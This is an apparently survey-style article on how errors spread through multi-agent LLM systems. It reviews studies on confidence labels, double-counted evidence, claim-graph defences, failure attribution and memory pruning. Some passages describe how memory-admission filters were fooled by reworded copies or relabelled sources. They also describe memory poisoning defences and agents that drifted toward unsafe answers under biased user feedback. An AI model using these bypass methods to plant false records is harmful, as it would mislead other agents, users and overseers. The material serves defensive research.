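Agents often pass on summaries, which can keep a claim but drop the doubt attached to it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a related loss in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. In their experiments, one agent correctly found that a requirement had to be met before work could continue. When the next agent received this status directly, the requirement always remained binding. When it received a summary or a plan instead, the requirement repeatedly became a caveat that the agent could mention and then ignore.

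Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that ordinary handoffs also hide uncertainty. An agent that barely prefers one search query to another sends the same kind of query as an agent that is certain. In their tests, passing on a signal of uncertainty made the receiving agent less overconfident for every model they tried. They add that a single number cannot show how to respond to the uncertainty. A label of 60% might mean that the evidence is weak, which calls for another search, or that the question is ambiguous, which calls for asking the user.

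One proposed solution is to pass on part of the first model's internal activity. In a small experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this predicted uncertainty better than a score or a written explanation did. But it requires access to the models' internals, which developers using commercial models usually lack. They can more easily add a separate field for the label, which the software copies unchanged.

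When a summary combines claims, the result needs a new confidence label. Suppose a conclusion requires three independent claims to be true, and they are labelled 90%, 90% and 60%. The chance that all three are true is only about 49%. An agent that copies the highest label, or even the average, will make the conclusion look much more certain than it is.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An agent that combines confidence labels from other agents can become overconfident even if each label is calibrated. Suppose three agents each say that a claim is 80% likely to be true, and that before hearing from them it seemed as likely to be true as false. Each report gives odds of 4 to 1. If the agents used independent evidence, the combined odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98.5%. If all three passed on what the same source indicated, the probability is still 80%.

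Many cases fall between these extremes. Three agents might read the same document but make different mistakes, so a second reading adds some information. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows that when errors follow a normal distribution, the formula for the effective number of judges also applies to reports. At a correlation of 0.5, three reports are worth 1.5 independent ones. Applying this roughly to the example gives odds of 4^1.5 = 8 to 1, or 89%.

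Bara tested the effect of double counting with a small language model that read memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue. Software combined the estimates into a range that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. With one estimate, the range contained it 94% of the time. When the software treated 32 estimates from the same memo as independent, the range was much too narrow and contained the true value only 26% of the time. A method that accounted for the shared memo produced ranges that contained the true value between 85% and 94% of the time. When 16 estimates came from 16 separate memos, the two methods did equally well.

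A receiving agent can't reliably tell independent reports from copies by reading them, because independent observers may use the same words and copies may use different ones. Bara tried a filter that grouped reports with similar wording. Changing how the reports were written altered the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources altered it by 0.04.

Some recent models combine evidence well when told exactly how the reports are related. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports from two sources, along with the correlation between reports from the same source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed them almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three copies of one report as about 2.9 independent reports.

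Telling a model to count each source once helped only some models. The instruction improved Haiku's estimates when the reports were copies. It made the estimates of Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol worse when reports with the same source label had independent errors, because it led these models to discard useful evidence that they had been weighing correctly.

A note about shared sources can also have too much effect. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of claims when given one news report, 76% when given three copies and 86% when given five. With a note that the three copies had one source, it rejected every claim, including true ones. The other three judges accepted most claims despite the note.

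Repeated evidence can mislead even when the wording differs. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that medical fact-checking models give too much credit to several papers from the same clinical trial, even when the models recognise the connection. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read the same feed accepted rumours more than half the time under majority voting. A judge with access to the original material did not bring the rate below half. The paper suggests that agents should record which evidence supports a conclusion and which connections they added themselves. Later agents could then recognise repeated evidence and trace what to correct if a premise turns out to be false.

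## Recording where claims came from and withdrawing false ones

Unlike a confidence label, a provenance record shows where a claim came from and which later conclusions rest on it. With this record, software can identify a claim that has already failed a check, and a person who finds an error can trace what else it affected.

### Passing the record along with the claim

The simplest approach is to attach the record to each message and let the agents decide how to use it. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested this in chains of five agents running small models (4 to 8 billion parameters). They started with claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next one, although it received no new evidence. The agents passed on either text alone or a structured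 record containing the claim, its source, its evidence, its history and its status as unsupported.

When the same model filled all five positions, the final text kept the meaning of the original claim in 97% of cases with the record and 63% without it. With a different model in each position, the figures were 96% and 31%. The record also nearly stopped the agents from adding unsupported details.

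However, nothing in this system checks or blocks claims, so an unsupported claim still reaches the end, only less distorted. That helps a later fact-checker, which can look up the original claim. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the provenance, because the structured record had a separate field for the claim, which makes copying easy, and Cao and Dou did not test that format without the provenance.

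The agents did not always preserve the record. In the mixed chain, Mistral 7B returned the complete record in only 65% of cases, so it is safer to have software keep it outside the agents' text.

### One message and the claim graph

The defence in *From Spark to Fire* works this way. Software intercepts every message between agents and maintains a graph of atomic claims. Each claim in the graph has a source and a time, and links show which claims support or contradict one another. The graph keeps confirmed claims separate from unverified ones, and the software treats every new claim as untrusted, whichever agent wrote it. Xie and colleagues describe the process roughly as follows:

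1. GPT-4o-mini splits the message into atomic claims.
2. A small language model compares each claim with the confirmed part of the graph. It labels the claim confirmed if it follows from what is there, contradicted if it conflicts with it, and uncertain otherwise.
3. A policy determines what happens to uncertain claims. The lightest setting passes them on with a warning tag. The middle setting verifies those from hub agents, such as coordinators and summarisers, and tags the rest. The strictest setting verifies them all.
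4. To verify a claim, the software retrieves evidence and GPT-4o-mini judges it. True claims join the confirmed part of the graph, and false ones count as contradicted. If the evidence settles nothing, the claim stays uncertain and keeps its tag.
5. If no claim is contradicted, the software releases the message. Otherwise it returns the message to its writer with the rejected claims, the evidence against them and an instruction to rewrite. After a set number of attempts, it removes any claims that are still contradicted and releases the rest.

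Suppose a coordinator writes, "The script needs version 2 of the library and runs on Linux", when the script needs version 3. The graph already lists the Linux claim as confirmed, so that part passes. It contains nothing about the library, so the version claim is uncertain. On the lightest setting, the software would send that claim on with a tag. On the other two, it would look the claim up, find version 3 in the library's documentation and return the message to the coordinator. Once the coordinator has corrected the message, the software verifies the new claim and adds it to the graph.

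If a tester later asks for version 2, the software can reject the request at the second step without another search. A fact-checking agent that starts from scratch with each message would have to look up the library again.

### Containment, usable results and cost

Xie and colleagues tested the defence in MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, with four agents in each. The agents worked on three sets of 20 tasks, which involved analysing income data, solving multi-step mathematics problems, and answering school science questions using Wikipedia. In each run, the researchers planted one false claim in either plain or authoritative wording. They ran each defence 1,080 times.

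The comparison included self-review, which Xie and colleagues call self-reflection, and two existing kinds of guard. The token counts and times below are averages over runs that ended in a usable, uninfected result.

| Defence | Uninfected | Usable and uninfected | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 0.32 | 0.32 | 12,749 | 92 |
| Claim graph, lightest | 0.89 | 0.88 | 21,227 | 150 |
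| Claim graph, middle | 0.93 | 0.91 | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim graph, strictest | 0.94 | 0.93 | 57,610 | 218 |
| Message guard (AGrail) | 0.79 | 0.11 | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 0.76 | 0.16 | 13,323 | 65 |

Self-reflection kept about 85% of results uninfected when the planted error was plainly worded, but only 6% when the wording was authoritative, which is why its average was low. The lightest setting of the claim graph kept 97% and 86% uninfected, respectively. Plainly worded errors rarely infected undefended groups either, so the defence mattered mainly against the authoritative ones.

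Most of the gain came from the lightest setting. Moving to the strictest one raised the share of usable results by 5 percentage points and nearly tripled token use.

The token counts also exclude failed runs. If those used as many tokens as the successful ones, each usable result would take about 24,000 tokens with the lightest setting and 40,000 with self-reflection. The claim graph could therefore use fewer tokens per usable result where errors are this common. But every run here contained a planted error, and the comparison would be different in a system where most runs succeed anyway.

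The middle setting used clearly more tokens than the lightest setting and clearly fewer than the strictest only in MetaGPT. In AutoGen, where agents share one group chat with no central coordinator, it used about as many tokens as the lightest. In LangGraph, where a supervisor directs the work, it used almost as many as the strictest.

The message guard and the control-flow guard do much better on containment than on usable results, because a run that produces nothing useful can still count as uninfected. The message guard replaced any message it judged unsafe with a placeholder, so the next agent lost everything else in the message too. The control-flow guard checked whether each handoff between agents was allowed, and blocked or rerouted those that weren't. In AutoGen, with plainly worded errors, the message guard kept every result uninfected, but only 8% were usable. Both guards came from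 work on other safety problems, so their poor results here don't show that they fail at their original purpose.

### Detection without rollback

Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the strictest version one at a time.

| Version | Uninfected | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without splitting messages into claims | 40.0% | 11,663 | 78 |
| Without screening and verification | 14.4% | 14,708 | 52 |
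| Without blocking or rollback | 3.1% | 34,991 | 86 |
| No defence | 2.2% | 7,365 | 41 |

Without blocking or rollback, the system still screened and verified claims but couldn't stop a message. It used almost five times as many tokens as the system with no defence, the most of any version in this comparison, and kept hardly any more results uninfected. Detecting errors had little value unless the system acted on them, and the same problem seems to have limited the first gate in Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline.

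In the spreading model fitted to some of the defended runs, the defence appeared to work entirely by lowering transmission. In LangGraph, the transmission rate, b, fell from 0.42 to 0.07 with the lightest setting and 0.04 with the strictest. The final share of infected agents fell from 80% to 18% and 4%, respectively. The recovery rate, r, fell to 0, so there is no sign that the defence helped agents recover from errors they had already adopted.

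### Weak points of the claim graph

The results for LangGraph were worse. With one kind of authoritative wording, all three settings kept 76.7% of results uninfected, so verifying more claims made no difference. The paper does not explain why, but the knowledge base may have lacked the relevant facts, or the verifier may have accepted the false claims. With the other kind of wording, the lightest setting kept only 58% uninfected, compared with about 85% for the other two.

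A more general concern is that Xie and colleagues built the knowledge base themselves. If it covered the facts behind the planted errors well, the tests show what the defence can do under good conditions, and a real system would more often have to leave claims uncertain. The lightest setting never verifies new claims, so it can reject an error only if the graph already contains a conflicting fact. The researchers do not specify which facts the graph contained at the start.

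The most serious weakness is that the defence would protect any false claim the software confirmed. Later messages repeating the claim would pass without further checks. An agent that stated the truth would get its message back with the false claim attached as evidence, and after enough attempts the software would delete the true statement. The paper describes no way to remove a claim from the confirmed part of the graph.

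Such mistakes can happen at the first comparison. In a separate test, the small model wrongly confirmed 2.3% of the claims that did not follow from the evidence, and 80% of all the claims it confirmed were right. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 52 claims, of which the model confirmed five, one of them wrongly, so the true error rate could be quite different. A larger version of the model made no such mistakes on the same test.

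### Withdrawing a claim after others have used it

This defence performs rollback before the next agent reads the message. If a claim is found to be false after that, other agents may already have used it, and someone has to find everything that depends on it.

*AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) describes a ledger for AI research agents that records which evidence each claim depends on, and which decisions and manuscript sentences depend on the claim. When evidence changes, the software works on a private copy of the ledger, follows the links to everything affected and checks the result for consistency. It then either saves the whole change or discards it.

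The links have to show whether a claim needs all of its evidence or only some of it. In the earlier example, the claim that Norvik's sales rose by 17.5% needs the figures for both years, so it has to be withdrawn if either figure is. But if a newspaper and a planning record each confirm that the company opened a plant in Ohio, that claim can stay when only one of them is withdrawn.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on 815 simulated changes. With complete and correct links, the ledger found every claim that had lost its support. A version that recorded only links between pairs of items found 20.5% of those claims. Another version withdrew everything downstream of the change, which missed nothing but also withdrew 30.3% of the claims that still had another sufficient source.

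When 5% of the links were missing, 17.2% of the invalid statements stayed in the manuscript, and when 10% were missing, 24.2% did. One reason is that a withdrawal may have to pass through several links to reach a conclusion. If it has to pass through four, and each has a 95% chance of being on record, it reaches the conclusion only 81% of the time. Adding 10% false links left 23.4% of the invalid statements in place, because a false link can look like a second source.

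Software generated these cases along with the correct links, so the results show that the ledger follows its own rules. The most important open question is how well real agents would record the links. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) points out that research on truth-maintenance systems, dating back to 1979, settled how to withdraw a claim when the records of its support are correct. Those systems worked with formal records, whereas agents write in ordinary language. In *PACMI* (2026), which applies the older approach to agents' memories, a language model has to infer how new evidence relates to what is already stored.

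Good records can also save work, since a system needs to recheck only the conclusions whose support has changed. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) reports that this selective rechecking was nearly as safe as checking everything and took 37% fewer verification calls. There is less evidence about provenance systems as a whole, and the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found no benchmark that tests the complete provenance chain.

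### Finding the agent at fault

If developers know only that the final result is wrong, they first have to identify the agent responsible and the step at which the run went wrong, which is called failure attribution. The software by Xie and colleagues can reconstruct a claim graph from old logs for this purpose, but they do not report how accurately it finds the source of an error.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several attribution methods on 220 failed runs of three agent systems, one of which used a single agent. The best method that relied only on saved records identified the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Without the agents' inputs and details of the system's setup, accuracy fell to 54% for agents and 17% for steps. Many logs contain only what each agent wrote, so also saving what it read would help considerably.

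These figures come from tests in which the method also had the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, the best method identified the right agent 59.1% of the time and the right step 26.1% of the time. Rerunning parts of the failed runs raised step accuracy to only 27.6%. At that accuracy, software that automatically withdrew the output of the step it identified as the error would usually withdraw the wrong one. A list of likely steps for a person or a fact-checking agent to examine would be more useful.

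The agent at fault is also not always the one that introduced the falsehood. Chen and colleagues hold a verifier responsible if it was supposed to catch an error and missed it. This rule makes sense for a developer who wants to improve the system, but anyone trying to withdraw the claim still needs to know where it began.

Recording where information came from does not show which agent misused it. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. A record of sources would lead back to the program, whose output was correct.

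BLADE estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on and examines whether the agent used them faithfully. It labels each handoff as introducing, passing on or repairing an error, and considers these findings alongside the full log. On the four datasets where Guo and colleagues tested the parts separately, using only the links between steps gave mixed results. Examining the handoffs added 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points to step accuracy. On three datasets, examining a selected 13% to 23% of the handoffs worked at least as well as examining all of them.

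Some attribution scores are inflated because planted errors can be easy to recognise. *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark with 12,326 failed runs, plants an error at a known step so that the correct answer is certain. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of these runs, all from one agent system. A simple classifier that looked at the words in each step separately found the planted error every time, while GPT-4.1, reading the whole run, found it 58.8% of the time. Because the classifier could not compare steps, it must have recognised the style of the planted text.

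On a different benchmark, the same kind of classifier found 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, which agents made on their own. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The two kinds of error came mostly from different types of tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a method that does well on planted errors may be much less useful on natural ones.

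A step's position in the run can also help identify it as the source of an error. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always blaming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. In most of these failures, the agent gave up, and the labels placed the fault at that point. The researchers could confirm a decisive step by replaying the run in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the rule did little better than chance.

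Some failures may have no single correct answer about which step caused them. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that people can reasonably disagree because they have different ideas of what the agents should have done. Its benchmark records the share of annotators who blamed each step instead of requiring them to agree on one.

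## Storing and deleting memories according to their results

Provenance records help to withdraw a claim once someone has found it to be false. But agents also store finished tasks as examples for later ones, and a bad example may not contain any single claim that a fact-checker could look up. If tasks tend to go badly when an agent uses a certain memory, software can still delete, or prune, that memory without knowing what is wrong with it.

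### How agents copy their own mistakes

After a task, the software saves the task and the agent's solution. When a new task arrives, the software finds the most similar saved tasks and adds them, with their solutions, to the prompt as worked examples. The model doesn't change, but it gets better examples to work from. In *Building Self-Improving LLM Agents*, vsanimator summarises research in which agents improved at multi-step tasks by learning from their own earlier attempts.

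Storing bad examples is dangerous because agents imitate them too. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's solution usually closely resembled the stored solution, a pattern they call experience-following.

Suppose an agent has to count the patients who had a certain test, but writes code that counts the tests instead. If the software stores that code and later retrieves it for a similar question, the agent will probably adapt it and repeat the mistake. The store then holds two wrong examples, and the software may retrieve both for the next question.

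To measure this effect, Xiong and colleagues compared an ordinary driving agent, which retrieved its own past solutions, with one that retrieved correct solutions to the same tasks. The agent with correct solutions did better from the start. Its lead grew when the ordinary agent stored everything or whatever a weak evaluator approved. When the ordinary agent stored only good solutions, the lead shrank, and after about 2,000 tasks the ordinary agent was ahead. This is possible because the "correct" solutions were paths driven by humans, which are not always the best examples for a model to imitate.

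### Choosing what to store

Xiong and colleagues tested three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital patients' electronic records, one planned a car's path over the next few seconds, and one identified attacks in network traffic. Each agent worked alone, with its own memory store.

The researchers varied which results went into the store. The figures below show the share of tasks each agent got right. They are from the version of the paper published in 2026 and appear in Ida (2026), a Japanese reading-group talk on the paper in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*.

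| What the agent stored | Medical records | Driving | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (a fixed set of correct examples) | 16.8% | 40.1% | 71.5% |
| Every result | 13.1% | 32.3% | 59.9% |
| Results approved by GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | 36.9% | 74.0% |
| Results approved by GPT-4.1-mini | 32.2% | 40.0% | 68.8% |
| Results approved by a trained GPT-4.1-mini | 34.7% | 47.4% | 79.5% |
| Only results that matched the known answers | 38.5% | 51.0% | 85.4% |

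All three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. Storing only correct results worked best by a clear margin, and more than doubled accuracy on medical records.

The two untrained models were unreliable evaluators. They helped a lot on medical records, but neither outperformed the fixed memory in driving, and GPT-4.1-mini did worse than the older GPT-4o-mini on network intrusion. Training GPT-4.1-mini on 300 labelled examples for each task made it a useful evaluator for all three agents. Ida questions whether 300 examples are cheap to produce, especially for tasks where the correct answer is hard to define.

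The published version adds a synthetic task in which an agent predicts the output of a hidden mathematical function, so the researchers could measure each record's error exactly. Accuracy was 67.5% with the fixed memory and 55.5% when the agent stored everything. As the researchers lowered the maximum error allowed in a stored record, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 65.8%, 67.4% and finally 71.0%. Only the strictest limit beat the fixed memory, so on this task a small store of correct examples worked better than one that included moderately inaccurate examples.

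### Deleting by use and by usefulness

Filtering new records doesn't remove those already in the store. Xiong and colleagues tried two rules for doing that, separately and together.

One rule deletes records that the agent rarely retrieves. If f(t) is the number of times the agent has retrieved a record by task t, and t′ is the time of an earlier check, the software deletes the record when

f(t) − f(t′) ≤ α.

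For the medical records agent, the checks were 200 tasks apart and α was 0, so the software deleted any record that the agent had not retrieved during those 200 tasks. The agent retrieved four records per task, so at most 800 different records could survive a check, however long the agent ran. For the other two agents, the checks were 300 tasks apart and α was 1.

This rule saves space but is not based on whether a record is correct, so the agent keeps a false record that it uses every day and deletes a correct one about a rare disease that it rarely needs.

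The other rule deletes records that have led to poor results. Suppose an agent has used a record in f tasks, and an evaluator gave their results the scores u₁ to u_f. The software deletes the record when

f ≥ n and (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_f) / f ≤ β.

Here n, the minimum number of uses, was five, and β is the lowest acceptable average. The minimum protects a good record from deletion after one unlucky task. But with this minimum, a bad record can affect five tasks before the software removes it, and may stay indefinitely if the agent seldom retrieves it.

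The first version of the paper, from 2025, writes the combined rule as the product of the two conditions, each equal to 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. This rule should delete fewer records than either rule alone, because it deletes a record only when both conditions hold. On medical records, however, it left fewer in the store than either rule did. The store held 248 records with the combined rule, 302 with the retrieval rule alone and 784 with the usefulness rule alone, compared with 1,012 without deletion.

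Those numbers fit a rule that deletes a record when either condition holds. The retrieval rule kept 30% of the records and the usefulness rule kept 77%. If the two worked independently, about 23% of the records, or roughly 235, would survive both. The paper's appendix gives only the settings, but Ida also describes the combined rule as "periodic OR history". The printed formula is therefore almost certainly a mistake.

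The 2025 version compares the rules using a reliable evaluator, which knew the correct answers, and a weak one. The weak evaluator was a language model or, for medical records, the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. In each case, the same evaluator decided what to store and delete. The number of stored records is in brackets.

| Evaluator and rule | Medical records | Driving | Network intrusion |
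|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, no deletion | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Reliable, by retrieval | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| Reliable, by usefulness | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Reliable, both | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |
| Weak, no deletion | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Weak, by retrieval | 30.3% (379) | 36.4% (426) | 59.6% (163) |
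| Weak, by usefulness | 32.0% (1,818) | 34.0% (1,019) | 53.1% (1,115) |
| Weak, both | 29.5% (377) | 35.6% (372) | 53.8% (160) |

With a reliable evaluator, deleting records based on their usefulness helped all three agents, though it helped the driving agent only slightly. Deleting records based on retrieval removed 60% to 85% of them and never lowered performance by more than 1.5 percentage points.

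The results in the published version are mostly similar. Its scores for network intrusion are much higher, but deletion by usefulness still raises them by about the same amount, from 85.4% to 89.6%. Deletion by retrieval looks less harmless in this version, because it lowers accuracy on network intrusion by 4.6 points. On the synthetic task, all the rules lower accuracy, including deletion by usefulness (from 71.0% to 69.8%).

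Deletion helped even when the store accepted only correct results. Xiong and colleagues' explanation is that a correct solution can be a bad example. The search software may match two traffic scenes even though the right response is to brake in one and continue in the other, so the stored solution for the first scene misleads the agent in the second. On medical records, the deleted and kept memories came from tasks about equally similar to the new ones, but the solutions in the deleted memories were much less similar to those the new tasks required. This kind of pruning therefore removes unhelpful memories as well as false ones.

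The researchers also sorted the medical and driving tasks into three groups by type and had the agents work through one group after another, which changed performance only a little. With this ordering, using both rules worked better on medical records than deletion by usefulness alone, probably because a stored record from an earlier group could keep its good average long after the agent stopped needing it.

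### Why a weak evaluator makes pruning harmful

The worst result in the table is for network intrusion with the weak evaluator, where deletion by usefulness reduced accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. The evaluator probably removed good records and approved worse ones in their place. A shortage of examples alone does not explain the drop, because the store ended up slightly larger than it was without deletion.

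Evaluator errors can cause the software to delete many good records. Suppose tasks succeed 90% of the time when the agent uses a good record and 30% of the time when it uses a bad one. The software deletes a record if the evaluator judges that no more than two of its first five tasks succeeded. If the evaluator is always right, this rule deletes 84% of the bad records and only 1% of the good ones. If the evaluator recognises only 60% of successes and mistakes half of all failures for successes, the rule deletes 44% of the bad records and 33% of the good ones.

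A record's score can be misleading even when the evaluator judges every result correctly. The medical agent used four examples at a time, and each result counted for or against all four. A good record that the software often retrieves alongside a bad one will therefore look worse than it is.

A language model's mistakes as an evaluator can also reinforce themselves. Ida notes that agents seemed to imitate their examples more closely when language models chose what to store. Ida tentatively attributes this to a loop in which the kinds of solutions the evaluator rates highly are stored, the agent copies them, and the evaluator approves the copies. The deletion rule can't break such a loop if it relies on the same evaluator.

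Xiong and colleagues describe the results of later tasks as free quality labels for stored memories, but these labels require no extra work only if something already checks the results. A coding agent may have a set of tests, and a driving simulator can report a collision. An agent that writes market reports may get no reliable signal and would then need a fact-checker or another verifier, whose accuracy would limit how well pruning by results works.

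### Misleading memories and biased feedback

User feedback is a tempting substitute for a verifier, because people provide it anyway. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, show how it can go wrong. They tested nine models up to GPT-5, again with each agent working alone. (This Xie is not the first author of *From Spark to Fire*.)

In 108 of the tests, an agent answered questions about topics such as health, finance and food safety, using a store that mixed correct memories with misleading ones. The misleading memories were mostly accurate but left out a warning or drew too broad a lesson, for example from one occasion when coffee relieved a headache. Each test had three rounds of related questions, and the agent's answers went into the store. In some runs, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained about safe answers that took extra time or money.

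Without feedback, the average share of unsafe answers across the nine models was 76% in the first round and 75% in the third. With biased feedback, it rose from 76% to 86%. GPT-5 gave fewer unsafe answers than most but was more sensitive to feedback. Its share rose from 49% to 59% without feedback and from 49% to 78% with biased feedback.

The software in these tests never deleted a memory because of feedback. But a system that used such ratings as the scores in the usefulness rule would tend to delete the careful advice and keep the risky shortcuts.

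Xie, Guo and colleagues tried two remedies. Instructing GPT-5 to examine memories critically lowered its share of unsafe answers in the first round from 49% to 29%. A tool for correcting memories lowered it to 16%, but with biased feedback the share rose to 46% by the third round. Agents with the tool could also search the web, so part of the gain may have come from outside sources. Most models also became less accurate at recognising misleading memories over successive rounds.

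In another 83 tests, agents carried out tasks such as sending emails, using stored workflows that contained unsafe steps. The correction tool had no web search in these tests and helped less, lowering GPT-5's share of unsafe results in the first round from 65% to 54%. The two Qwen models that were also tested without memory did about as badly as they did with it, so the unsafe behaviour here does not seem to have come mainly from memory. Memory mattered much more in the question tests, where Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers 27% of the time without memory and 67% of the time in the first round with it.

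### Filters for a shared memory

When several agents share a memory store, a false record can mislead agents that did not write it. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested filters that decide which claims may enter a shared store. Groups of six agents worked for six rounds on fictional scenarios. Each agent read its own sources and the shared store, then proposed claims to add. Finally, a separate agent answered a question using only the store.

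The researchers ran 100 setups with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. The table gives the shares of false and true claims that entered the store with Qwen3.5-9B, the main model in the study, and with Claude Opus 5, the most capable of the four.

| Rule for admitting a claim | Qwen3.5-9B, false / true | Claude Opus 5, false / true |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
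| A cited source supports it and none contradicts it | 100% / 96% | 67% / 53% |
| The same model judges it | 100% / 100% | 47% / 44% |
| Two sources support it, not counting near-identical copies | 31% / 13% | 25% / 11% |
| An authoritative type of source supports it | 16% / 48% | 12% / 35% |

Only the authoritative-source rule admitted a larger share of the true claims than of the false ones. This affects the share of records in a store that are false, which *ConsistencyGate* (2026) calls the contamination rate. The paper proposes a filter for a single agent's memory, but the measure applies equally well to a shared one. Suppose 10% of the proposed claims are false. At the admission rates for Claude Opus 5, about 4% of the stored records would be false under the authoritative-source rule. The figure would be 11% with the model's own judgment and 20% with the two-source rule, twice the rate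 with no filter.

The two-source rule still helped somewhat, because it admitted so little that agents had fewer chances to read something false. But it also left few answers in the store, and the final agent answered correctly in only 13% to 17% of cases, compared with 58% to 65% under the authoritative-source rule.

Filtering is important because the final agent rarely rejected what it read. When the store held one false claim and nothing that contradicted it, the agent repeated the claim in 97% to 99% of cases, with little difference between models. The agent had no other source, and the rates would probably be lower for one that could also search the web.

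The agent did better when a true claim appeared alongside the false one, giving only the false answer in 15% of cases. Including cases where it gave both answers, it stated the false one in 60% of cases with Qwen3.5-9B and 16% with Claude Opus 5. When three or more false claims appeared with a single true one, it gave only the false answer in 42% of cases. A pruning rule can therefore do more harm than the loss of one fact if it deletes the only correct record that contradicts an error. The evidence that true claims protect against false ones comes entirely from scenarios in which an authoritative source later confirmed the truth.

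All of the filters were fairly easy to fool. The two-source rule never admitted a false claim because of a word-for-word copy, but when the researchers reworded the copy, the final agent stated the false claim in 68% of cases. The authoritative-source rule blocked even the reworded copy until the researchers labelled it as an official register instead of a web page. The final agent then stated the false claim in 70% of cases.

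Li and colleagues also tested the two-source rule with perfect information about which sources were copies. The rule rejected every copied claim, true or false, but accepted 95% of the false claims that had a second, independent source, because independent sources can both be wrong.

Two existing tools did not help much either. Mem0, a memory system that merges duplicates as it saves them, removed much repetition but had little effect on how often the final agent stated something false. A-MemGuard, which checks whether a claim is consistent with its sources and with stored memories, rejected at most 18% of the false claims. With Claude Opus 5, it rejected none of them but withheld a third of the true ones. Every false claim came with a source that supported it, so checking for consistency gave no grounds for rejecting it.

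In another test, the researchers stopped the agents from reading the shared store. Groups running Claude Opus 5 then proposed about a quarter as many claims, but the number of false claims that entered the store only fell from 28 to 27. Nearly all the false claims evidently came from the sources, and agents that could read the store mostly repeated what it already held. The results are therefore better evidence about false outside information than about the self-copied mistakes that Xiong and colleagues studied. These filters ran in groups of agents, but neither study tested deletion by usefulness in a memory that several agents share. Deletion might work faster there because more agents would use each record, but an example that helps one agent could mislead another with a different role.

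### Quarantine and leftover conclusions

A filter that can only accept or reject records must do one or the other even when the evidence is poor. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a defence against deliberate memory poisoning in groups of agents, scores each record for risk using its text and information about its origin. It rejects forbidden content, but it also rewrites some records before storing them and quarantines certain suspicious ones, keeping them but making them inactive.

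Quarantine makes a wrong decision easier to undo, because a person or a fact-checking agent can release the record later. But if nobody reviews the quarantined records, the true ones are as unavailable to the agents as if they had been deleted. The software checks records again when an agent searches the store and before one agent's memory reaches another, so a record that is inactive for its author stays inactive for the rest of the group.

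Deleting or deactivating a record also doesn't remove conclusions that an agent has already drawn from it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested a filter that hides withdrawn facts from agents. The filter prevented every unsafe action as long as the agent never wrote to the store. In a further test, the agent acted on a withdrawn fact and then saved its decision through the memory system's usual procedure. In 22 runs, the system kept that decision as an active record, and 19 of those runs were unsafe even with the filter on. The filter didn't hide the decision because it looked like any other current memory. To catch it, the software would also need to record which memories the decision relied on.

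## Expiring and condensing old memories

Age can be a reason to delete a memory, as well as bad results, because many false records were true when an agent stored them. A note that a customer lives in Boston becomes false when the customer moves, but an agent may still act on it or repeat it to other agents months later.

Software handles old memories in three main ways. Decay gradually lowers a record's weight and then retires it. Supersession replaces a record when a newer one gives a different value for the same fact. Condensing turns many records into a short rule and then deletes the originals. *Let Them Sleep* (Chauhan, Revankar and colleagues, 2026) combines all three in a single agent's memory.

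### Decay and supersession

Chauhan and colleagues give each rule in memory a strength that falls in steps:

strength at time t = P × d^n, where n = (t − t₀) / W, rounded down.

P is the starting strength, t₀ the starting time, W the length of each step, and d the decay factor, a number between 0 and 1. The software retires a rule when its strength drops below a threshold.

The researchers do not report the values they used, so suppose that P is 1, d is 0.8, each step lasts 20 tasks and the threshold is 0.3. The rule's strength is 0.8 after 20 tasks, 0.64 after 40 and 0.33 after 100. After 120 tasks it falls to 0.26, and the software retires the rule. With d = 0.9, the rule would last 240 tasks, and with d = 0.5 only 40.

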